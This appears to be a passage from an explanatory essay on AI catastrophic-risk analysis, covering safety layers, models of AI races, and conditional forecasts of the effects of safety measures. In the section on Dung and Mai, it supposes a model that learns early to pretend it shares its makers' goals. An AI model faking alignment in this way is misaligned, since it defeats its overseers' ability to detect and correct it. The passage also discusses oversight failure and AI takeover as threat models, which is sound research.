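Either of two changes to the example reverses this result. The first is that the measure also works on strong systems and brings their chance of failing below 30 percent. The second is that development continues after an early failure. If it always continues (unless the failure was itself a catastrophe), the total risk is 10.45 percent without the measure and 10.09 percent with it, even if the measure does nothing for strong systems. In that case, the measure still raises the total risk if more than about one in eleven early failures would have ended development.

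The four premises leave out what happens after the first failure. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne discuss this objection, which they call holism, and give a good example. A terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. If we save it, the first attack will be worse because it will hit the town, but we should obviously save the village anyway. They reply that with AI, nobody can be sure that the later disasters will happen regardless.

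Another form of holism is the view that people learn from failures. One reply is that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse. That is true for a climber, who has to start again from the ground after each fall, but AI developers keep what they have built and can resume near the point where they failed. An early failure therefore protects against a later one only if it stops the developers or teaches them something.

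Optimists reject the first premise and hope that safety will improve faster than danger grows. The philosophers doubt this because safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, each further step towards perfection is harder than the last, and danger will sometimes get ahead even if the two stay evenly matched on average. These are good reasons to expect a failure eventually, given unlimited time, but they do not make one certain within a stated period such as twenty years.

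If a future without any failure is possible, the third premise is about the wrong quantity. Suppose the chances of catastrophe are the same as before, and that without a measure, 80 of 100 possible futures contain an early failure and 20 a late one. With the measure, 10 contain a late failure and 90 contain none. The measure raises the average power of AI at its first failure, but it cuts the risk of catastrophe from 4.8 to 2 percent.

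People can also try to limit the damage from a failure, which would undermine the second premise. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne respond that such efforts may make the time of failure more variable, which increases the expected damage if damage grows steeply with time. For example, if damage equals the square of the number of years before failure, a certain failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage, while an even chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 does 125 on average. But the probability of a catastrophe cannot keep growing steeply, because it cannot exceed 100 percent. They accept a similar limit for the climber, since a fall gets no worse once it is certain to be fatal. They also accept that handles fixed to the cliff could be a great idea, because she could use them both to climb and to break her fall.

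In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader objected that some safety advocates mainly want a halt to AI development. A halt keeps AI from becoming more powerful, so the third premise is false for a halt. The argument therefore does not show that safety work in general raises the risk, only that a measure could do so if it prevents small failures, does little to prevent large ones, and removes a warning that people would have acted on.

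### Safety in layers

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) divides the future by the ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. Failing that, powerful AI systems might have goals that do not lead them to destroy humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable any systems whose goals would lead them to do so (oversight). Each of these is a layer of safety, and humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The paper also counts near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction, and it considers a period of a few thousand years.

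The probability of destruction is the product of four probabilities, each the chance that one layer fails given that the earlier layers have failed. If every layer has a 50 percent chance of working, the probability of destruction is 6.25 percent. It rises to about 66 percent if each layer has a 10 percent chance of working and falls to 0.01 percent if each has a 90 percent chance. Moderate disagreements about the layers therefore lead to much larger disagreements about the total.

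In this model, strengthening one layer always lowers the risk if the others stay the same. But strengthening one layer can weaken another. *AI Survival Stories* gives an invented example in which a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the disaster is avoided, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger system evades the technology and destroys humanity. If each of four layers has a 50 percent chance of working, raising the chance of alignment to 60 percent lowers the risk from 6.25 to 5 percent. But if the same work also reduces the chance of a ban to 37.5 percent, the risk returns to 6.25 percent.

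The same uncertainty decided the climbing argument, and the historical evidence on it is mixed. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that the *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships and that nuclear accidents made reactors much harder to build. But cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution kills about seven million, and neither has led to a general ban. The philosophers recommend preparing to win a ban if an accident happens. They do not conclude that people should allow accidents, and in a later reply to critics they stress that they do not support causing them.

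A failed attempt at a ban could also do harm. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) describes a future in which a frightening accident dries up funding for AI research, but a powerful AI emerges anyway, mostly by improving itself. People would then understand it less well and have weaker means of controlling it than if the research had continued.

Grossi also shows how easily layers can depend on each other. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if those systems are aligned. If half of the 50 percent chance of successful oversight comes from such methods, a failure of alignment cuts that chance to 25 percent and raises the probability of destruction from 6.25 to 9.375 percent. The multiplication rule is still correct, but the 50 percent figure for oversight should have been replaced with the chance that oversight works after alignment has failed.

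The error can be far larger with more layers. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten if they always coincide. The researchers then compared seven real techniques. Three that fit easily into current training methods share almost all of the weaknesses the researchers considered. These are training a model on human ratings, training it on another AI's ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three might fail, for example, if a model learned early on to pretend that it shared its makers' goals. Dung and Mai call their comparison exploratory, and it rests on argument, not measured failure rates.

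### Missing scenarios and uneven divisions

Analysts can only estimate the probability of scenarios they have thought of. In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung describes a scenario that fits the four layers badly, in which many powerful AI systems have harmful goals but each stops the others from taking control. Analysts who overlook ways to survive will overestimate the risk, while those who add up ways to be destroyed will underestimate it if they miss some. Dung therefore uses survival stories to set an upper bound on the risk and destruction stories to set a lower bound, and recommends using both. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this in principle but doubt that their list misses much.

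Bounds on the level of risk give little information about the direction of an effect. If R₀ lies between 2 and 10 percent and R₁ between 1 and 9 percent, R₁ − R₀ could be anything from −9 to +7 percentage points. The direction depends on how the action works in the scenario that the analyst missed. In the three-scenario example without a shift, a missing scenario with a probability of only 0.02 would reverse the direction if the action raised the risk within it by more than 4.9 points.

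Adding a scenario called "everything else" does not solve the problem, because nobody knows what probability to give it. Grossi adds a layer for unknown ways to survive and gives it a 50 percent chance of working, which halves the probability of destruction from 6.25 to about 3.1 percent. Someone equally ignorant could count four separate ways to survive in that layer, each with a 50 percent chance, and get 0.39 percent, about an eighth of Grossi's result.

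People's judgments also depend on how finely someone has divided the possibilities. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description A has a degree of support, s(A), and the judged probability of A rather than B is s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(B)]. If someone unpacks A into the parts A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂),

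because naming the parts reminds people of possibilities they had neglected or makes them more vivid.

In one of their experiments, students estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a given cause. Those who judged "natural causes" as a whole gave an average of 58 percent. Those who judged the parts gave averages of 22 percent for heart disease, 18 percent for cancer and 33 percent for other natural causes, a total of 73 percent. For unnatural causes, the average was 32 percent for the whole, while the estimates for accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes added up to 53 percent.

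An analyst weighing benefits against harms can bias the comparison by dividing one side more finely than the other. In the experiment, unnatural causes make up 36 percent of the combined total (32 out of 90) when both categories are whole, but 48 percent (53 out of 111) when only unnatural causes are divided into parts. Rescaling the estimates to add up to 100 percent does not remove this bias. Similarly, a critic who lists six ways a safety measure could backfire and one way it could help is likely to make the harms seem more probable than they would in a balanced list, even if every item is reasonable. The analyst can guard against this by dividing both sides equally finely and asking a separate group to judge each side as a whole. If the two sets of answers give different directions, the result depends on the wording and the analyst has not found the direction.

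## Can safer technology or shared information make an AI race more dangerous?

An analyst who divides the future into scenarios still has to judge how people will respond to a measure in each one. If a discovery makes AI systems safer, rival developers may use the extra safety margin to build more powerful systems sooner, much as settlers moved in behind the new levees at Char Jabbar. Economists and political scientists have modeled such races. They assume that each competitor makes its best choice given what its rivals do, and they look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing only its own.

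### How competition can use up a safety gain

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe set out the safety-performance tradeoff model in a 2022 working paper. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, a page from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), introduces the model with a puzzle in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government about it, yet several years later the systems in use are just as risky as before.

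Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, attributes this to risk compensation. A company that accepts a higher risk of disaster can build a more capable system, which earns more if no disaster happens. After a safety discovery, the company can get the same performance at less risk or more performance at the same risk, and competition pushes it towards more performance.

Suppose companies can build a system with a performance of 10 at a 10 percent risk of disaster, 12 at 20 percent, or 14 at 40 percent. A discovery then halves the risk at every level. If the companies stay at 10, their risk falls to 5 percent. If competition moves them to 12, it is 10 percent again. If they moved to 14, it would be 20 percent, twice what it was before the discovery.

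This cannot happen to companies that are already at the performance boundary, where increasing performance is impossible or far too expensive. If 14 is the highest performance anyone can build and the companies are already building it, the discovery cuts their risk from 40 to 20 percent. So a small safety improvement may do the most good among reckless companies. Cautious companies still have room to increase performance, and in the model only the largest safety improvements are sure to make them safer.

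Risk compensation usually erodes the benefit of a safety technology without eliminating it, as with seat belts and bicycle helmets. Total risk rises in the model only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation calls these assumptions quite restrictive and thinks the result is highly unlikely to apply in practice. It also notes that the boundary might move if safety research helps people develop new technologies, as some critics fear interpretability research will. Some risk compensation would then return, though probably less than among companies far from the boundary.

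Reversal is more prominent in a related model of rivalry between states. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) conclude that if competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, the benefit of making those technologies safer will be "attenuated or reversed by risk compensation". A technology that everyone considers too dangerous to use does no harm, but competitors may start using it if it becomes somewhat safer.

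*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models a milder case, in which safer technology still reduces risk but faster racing offsets part of the benefit. Three laboratories race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with an assumed 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the laboratories kept to their old speed, the risk would fall to 63 percent. But they respond by raising the share of their computing power that goes to capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Faster racing also cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain from the larger improvements in the paper. These calculations start from an illustrative scenario, not from measurements of real laboratories.

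Subsidies can also have an uncertain effect on safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidizing safety-conscious developers does not reliably promote safety if they are only slightly more careful than their competitors.

### Competitors who learn each other's strength

A government or company might also try to calm a race by revealing how far it has got. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled the effect of such openness. Two countries compete to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has a research capability x, drawn at random from an even range between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety costs performance, so the country's performance is k = x − s. Country 1 wins with probability

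Pr(1 wins) = e^(m·k₁) ÷ [e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)].

This formula is a logistic contest function, and m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the chance of winning is 50 percent regardless of performance. A performance lead of 0.2 gives a 73 percent chance of winning if m is 5 and a 98 percent chance if m is 20.

The winner uses the technology, which succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster for both countries with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to the loser, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. The parameter η is enmity, or how much a country minds losing to its rival, so at η = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

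Suppose two equally capable countries both choose a safety of 0.8, with η = 0.9. Each has an expected payoff of 0.44. If one cuts its safety to 0.6, it gains a lead of 0.2. At m = 1 its payoff falls to 0.37, because the extra risk outweighs a slightly better chance of winning. At m = 5 its payoff rises to 0.46, and at m = 20 to 0.59. Cutting safety therefore raises a country's expected payoff only if a small lead makes a large difference to who wins.

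Both countries can reason this way, so they keep cutting safety until a further cut would lose them as much as it gains. Given the payoffs, two countries that know they are equal stop at s = 2/(mη), or stay at full safety if that number exceeds 1. With η = 0.9, they take no risk at m = 2, a 56 percent risk of disaster at m = 5, and a 78 percent risk at m = 10.

The model generalises *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in which the competitor with the higher performance always wins. This is the limit of the logistic formula as m goes to infinity, where the solutions are simple enough to show the effect of openness. A country that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety of x/(1 + η). If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety is its lead in capability divided by η. Safety is capped at 1 in both cases. The table gives the risk of disaster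 for two pairs of countries with η = 0.9.

| Capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both are public |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 50% | 0% |
| 1.9 and 1.9 | 0% | 100% |

In the first pair, the leader is not very capable and takes risks because it fears its rival may be stronger. Once it learns how far ahead it is, it can adopt full safety and still win. In the second pair, each country is strong enough to feel secure until it learns that the other is equally strong, and then any caution would make it lose the race.

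Whether openness helps on average depends on which pair is more common. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, these formulas give an overall risk of 63 percent with public information and 65 percent with private information. If they range from 0 to 3, the risk is 27 percent with public information and 13 percent with private information. A wider range makes close races rarer, but it does even more to reduce the chance that both countries are weak, which is the dangerous case under secrecy.

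Lower decisiveness makes openness safer relative to secrecy, because equal rivals quickly become more careful as a small lead loses value. In a simulation with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and η = 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was safer than private information when decisiveness (m) was below about 6, and riskier above that. They also prove that countries that do not know their own capability take no more risk than countries that know only their own. If the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, the risk rises because each country's caution partly benefits its rival.

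The historical cases in the paper illustrate these effects but do not test them. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the United States, which believed it was behind, rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that better information might have prevented the race. But the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so ignorance cannot fully explain the race.

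### Competitors who can respond

In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, each country chooses its level of safety only once, so neither can reward the other for holding back. In two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, competitors can watch each other and react.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop at every moment, up to a maximum speed of 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, advances at a speed g below 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard λ of a disaster that ends all their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, with α larger than β.

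The firms can race at full speed, or they can "pace" by advancing together along the threshold without any risk. If the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold, the result depends on two cut-offs:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

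The factor 1 − g is the extra speed a firm gains by racing. As safety research speeds up, this advantage shrinks, so a smaller hazard is enough to deter firms from racing. Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and λ = 0.3. At g = 0.5 the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1, so only racing is stable. At g = 0.8 they are 0.2 and 0.4, so either racing or restraint can happen. At g = 0.9 they are 0.1 and 0.2, and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety progress therefore favours restraint, which is the opposite of risk compensation.

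But the same result implies that a different kind of safety progress has the opposite effect. If g stays at 0.5 and a new safeguard lowers the hazard above the threshold from 1.2 to 0.4, the firms can no longer pace along the threshold permanently, which they could do before at no risk. If they race, the probability of disaster is 33 percent within one unit of time and approaches certainty in the long run. The effect of a safety measure therefore depends on whether it raises the level of capability that people can handle safely or only makes exceeding that level less deadly.

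Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain in this model. If an internal system becomes visible, and starts to affect profits and risk, only after a lag, a firm can race unnoticed during the lag and keep its lead once its rival finds out. At intermediate hazards, pacing can be sustained only if the lag is short enough. With the same α and β, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, the longest lag that still allows pacing is about 0.35 units of time if the hazard is 0.8, but only 0.09 if it is 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track a company's internal progress could shorten the lag.

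Openness has a more complicated effect if competitors can stop but never restart. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that the danger comes from developing new technology, not from using existing technology. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop no later than the point where the extra profit from continuing would not justify the extra risk, even if the rival stood still. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, there can be equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

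The firms may also suspect that their rival is reckless and would never stop. If trust is low, they race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster can both be equilibria, and more openness may at first make things worse. With faster news, a firm loses less by waiting until it is sure that its rival has stopped, but if both wait, neither stops. Early stopping becomes stable again only when news travels faster still.

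### Why the models disagree about openness

The models disagree mainly because they treat different things as information and allow different responses to it.

| Model | What a competitor learns | How it can respond | Effect of more openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | The rival's strength at the start | By choosing a level of safety once | Less risk if small leads matter little; possibly more if they decide the race |
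| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Whether the rival has stopped | By stopping for good | Stopping is easier, except sometimes at intermediate trust |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | The rival's unreleased progress | By changing speed at any time | Restraint is easier |
| *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | The rival's research findings | By using them at once | No reason to race |

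The effect of learning that two competitors are level depends heavily on the rules of the race. In a decisive race where each makes a single choice, it is the worst thing they can learn. But if they can keep adjusting their speed, level competitors are the ones who can move at the same pace, because neither has a lead to defend or a gap to close.

Publishing research findings is different from revealing how advanced a laboratory is. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, if every laboratory publishes every capability finding immediately, none can get ahead, and all slow to the pace that a common rule would set. The paper describes this as an ideal. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what is published. Publishing safety test results differs from both, because it may reveal a laboratory's strength without giving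 its rivals the means to match it.

### People in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race like this. They recruited volunteers online, paired them, and asked each to play a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

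If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit of money, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end won another 100 units, worth £2, and in a tie each player got 50. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

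These rules heavily penalized recklessness in two of the groups. Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 units each at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 27 at 60 percent and 7 at 90 percent.

The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people, from the second round on. Players chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 55.8 percent at 60 percent and 56.4 percent at 90 percent. The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and neither held: that players would behave more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that their willingness to gamble in a separate task would predict their choices in the race.

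The difference between the 10 percent group and the others is harder to interpret. It was statistically significant in simple comparisons but not in regressions that controlled for nationality, age and sex. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group.

The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left each player's first choice out of the regression. The effect also reversed for players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, with each step behind lowering the odds by about 16 percent. The claim that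 falling behind drives unsafe development is therefore much less certain than the title suggests.

The rival's behaviour was a stronger predictor. Among players whose last choice was Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (p = 0.002). This fits the idea that recklessness spreads by imitation or self-defence, but Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading it as cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything both players did before.

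### From models to real laboratories

The experiment can show that people often copy a rival's risky choice even when they lose most of their earnings if both act recklessly. It provides less evidence about catastrophe, since a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The players also had only a few pounds at stake and no regulators, boards or reputations to consider.

Analysts can use the models to show that an argument about direction is incomplete. Anyone who claims that safer technology must make a race safer has to explain why competitors will not use the gain to go faster. Predicting that it will make the race more dangerous requires explaining why competitors can go faster and why the extra speed would add more risk than the technology removes.

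An analyst applying the models to actual companies would need to know how decisive the race is, how great the hazard is, and how quickly each company learns what the others are doing. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that decisiveness is hard to quantify. In an earlier summary for a general audience, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager noted that the leading AI laboratories regularly published results on capabilities and still invested heavily in safety, contrary to what the 2016 model implied. They attributed this to uncertainty about how the technology would develop, which keeps decisiveness low, and so they favoured openness early in a race.

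That advice may be out of date, because the 2023 paper treated human-level AI as decades away and progress since then has been much faster than that. By the paper's reasoning, a race becomes more decisive as researchers grow surer of what it takes to win, and openness between close rivals then becomes more dangerous. But companies that meet repeatedly and can change speed are closer to the competitors in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, for whom openness helps. *Racing to Ruin* recounts that in January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Their statements match the preferences that restraint requires in these models, but they gave up nothing by making them.

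Companies may not weigh safety against performance in the way the models assume. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that the loss of usefulness is an important predictor of whether a safety measure is politically feasible, but perhaps not the main one, and that such models will probably fit some future situations well and others badly. Emery-Xu and colleagues also caution against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own, and recommend checking its assumptions against real races.

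## What have conditional forecasts found about measures against catastrophic risk?

Scenario tables and models of AI races need figures that nobody has measured. To estimate them, analysts can ask people for conditional forecasts, which are estimates of how probable one event is if another happens. When someone forecasts the risk of a catastrophe with and without a measure, the two forecasts also show whether that person expects the measure to raise or lower the risk.

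### Checking a forecaster's answers

Call the outcome U and the condition C. A forecaster's answers fit together only if

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C).

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of a catastrophe at 5 percent, the probability of an arms race at 20 percent, and the probability of a catastrophe in an arms race at 15 percent. Futures with an arms race contribute 0.2 × 15 = 3 percentage points to her 5 percent total. The other 2 points must come from the 80 percent of futures without one, so the risk in those futures is 2.5 percent. If she had said 30 percent instead of 15, futures with an arms race would contribute 6 points, which is more than her total, so she would have to change at least one answer.

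Researchers often compare P(U | C) with P(U) instead of with P(U | not C). This gives the same direction of effect but a smaller gap, equal to the full difference multiplied by P(not C). In this example the gap is 10 points instead of 12.5, and it would be close to zero if C were nearly certain.

Answers that pass the check can still be wrong. Even accurate answers show only that C and U are correlated, which doesn't prove that C causes U.

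### Conditional trees

Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried to identify the events that would most change people's minds about the risk from AI. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes hour-long interviews with 21 experts and 3 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions. The interviews were about the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a fall in the population below 5,000. Interviewees named events that they thought at least 10 percent likely and that would greatly change their estimate of this risk, usually at three successive dates. Such a chain of events is called a conditional tree.

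The researchers turned the events into 75 precisely worded questions and had eight superforecasters spend about a minute on each. They then picked a much shorter list using these quick answers and ratings from colleagues who knew the experts' views. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, and the survey prompted them to revise any answer in which P(C) × P(U | C) was greater than P(U).

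The researchers scored each question by how much a forecaster could expect to learn from its answer. They measured the distance between an updated probability p and the original probability q by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

The value of information is the average distance over the two possible answers:

P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U)).

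They divided this by its maximum, the amount the forecaster would gain by learning for certain whether U will happen. In the arms-race example the result is about 10 percent, so learning whether there will be an arms race would remove about a tenth of her uncertainty about the catastrophe.

Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites (p = .025). Among questions due to resolve later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. Part of the advantage may come from how the researchers selected the questions, since they kept most of the interview questions because they did well in the quick round but chose the website questions mainly for their popularity.

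The score doesn't show whether an event would raise or lower a forecaster's estimate of the risk. Exchanging C and "not C" leaves the score unchanged, so an event that would greatly reassure her can score as high as one that would alarm her. It also measures only what she expects would change her mind, not whether she would be right to change it.

With so few forecasters, one person can dominate an average. The highest-scoring question for 2030, with an average of 3.55 percent, was whether AI systems would be keeping large numbers of people from voting, moving freely or using their money. One superforecaster thought this 0.5 percent likely but said it would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent, which gave a score of 25 percent. Without that person, the average would be about 0.5 percent. Three of the other seven said the event would not change their estimate, and one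 said it would lower theirs.

On two questions, the superforecasters and a group of 11 more worried experts changed their estimates of extinction from AI in opposite directions. The first was whether specialists would judge by 2030 that pathogens able to cause extinction would soon be cheap and practical to make. A "yes" multiplied the superforecasters' estimates by 1.9 on average, and the experts' by 0.8. The second was whether the world would still lack an aligned AI of general ability in 2070. A "yes" multiplied the superforecasters' estimates by 0.8 and the experts' by 1.5. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the lack of an aligned system as a sign that no AI of general ability existed, aligned or not, which would be reassuring. Only five or six experts answered each question, so the disagreement may be due to chance in who was asked.

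Most of the questions concern warning signs, and few concern measures that a government or company could take. One comes close to addressing the dispute over whether an early disaster protects against a later one. The question was whether AI would kill more than a million people by 2050 and a panel of experts would then find that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the danger. The superforecasters thought this 6 percent likely, and assuming it happened multiplied their estimates of the probability of extinction by 23 on average. But the question combines a disaster with a failed response, so the answers don't show whether the forecasters thought a disaster alone would raise the later risk or lower it by provoking a strong response.

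### Language models and epidemics

A later study by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters conditional questions about specific safeguards. According to FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3 percent. The median estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

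In a separate scenario, in which AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median forecast of the risk was 1.25 percent. It fell to 0.4 percent if two safeguards were in force. The first would require AI companies to keep their leading models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its restrictions. The second would require firms that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. The median forecasts therefore imply that the two safeguards together would nearly cancel the increase in risk from AI.

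These medians would look much the same if a minority of the experts expected the opposite. If 30 of 46 experts think a safeguard lowers the risk and 16 think it raises it, the median can still fall as far as it would if all 46 agreed. Readers need the number of experts on each side to judge whether the direction is in dispute. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an online display of expert ratings, can at least show harmful effects. It colours the change in a risk's severity green if mitigations help and red if they don't.

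The median forecaster expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The 0.3 percent estimate depended on this mistake. By the coherence formula, someone who says 0.3 percent overall and 1.5 percent if AI passes the test can give AI at most a 20 percent chance of passing. Once AI had passed, that person's estimate should have risen to about 1.5 percent.

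A later survey found no such rise. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3 percent, though this survey defined the outbreak more broadly. The two surveys had different respondents, so people did not necessarily contradict themselves, but the result is a reason to doubt that people will update their beliefs as they said they would once a condition is met.

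The same 77 people also predicted the result of a randomised trial. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from the summer of 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed.

| Share of novices who completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
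|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Of the 153 participants, about five succeeded in one group and four in the other. The trial therefore can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction, but it makes a 27 percent success rate with language models very unlikely.

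The forecasters had underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test and overestimated how much it would help beginners with lab work. In this trial, a high test score was a poor proxy for practical help. Although much stronger models have appeared since, respondents who knew the result expected only 7 percent of novices with language models to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030.

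Sixty-five of the respondents then gave a new estimate of the outbreak risk. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. Looking only at the median, which fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, would miss the nine increases. The respondents who raised their estimates did not necessarily see the trial as bad news, because they had also seen other respondents' forecasts and some may have moved towards the group. For the same reason, the narrower range of estimates in the second round is only weak evidence that the forecasts had become more accurate.

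### Policies for AI developers

In 2023, about 20 forecasters and specialists compared policies at a workshop run by the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which had just organised an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) gives the median forecasts, most of which are based on answers from only five or six people.

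One policy, limiting computing power, might do harm by making the race among AI developers fiercer. Participants thought the limits would stop the leading companies from pulling ahead, so more developers would stay near the front. They put the chance of more than ten leading developers in 2030 at 68 percent with limits and 51 percent without. The group that discussed this agreed that the limits would probably still do more good than harm by slowing AI progress, but they only debated this net effect and did not forecast it. Participants expected other hardware policies to have little effect on the number of developers, though those policies could still affect the risk in other ways.

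The participants were more hopeful about restricting software that uses a language model to improve itself. Such software reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), and a rule could forbid the calls it needs. The participants put the chance of such self-improvement at 90 percent without API restrictions, 67 percent with them, and 60 percent if the United States also banned the open release of powerful models.

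The coherence formula suggests that API restrictions would achieve little by themselves. Participants gave them a 7 percent chance of existing by 2027 and a 5 percent chance of existing together with the ban, which leaves a 2 percent chance of restrictions without the ban. The probability of self-improvement averages 67 percent across all futures with restrictions, so it must be about 85 percent in those without the ban, only 5 points below the figure without restrictions. This result is fragile because the medians may come from different people. If the chance of both policies were 4 percent instead of 5, the 85 percent would fall to 76 percent.

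Participants also thought a scare would make regulation more likely. They gave American limits on computing power by 2025 a 30 percent chance if an AI incident serious enough to alarm a major government came first, and a 10 percent chance otherwise. The argument that safety measures can do harm by preventing small failures depends on such failures making regulation more likely, and on the resulting rules working.

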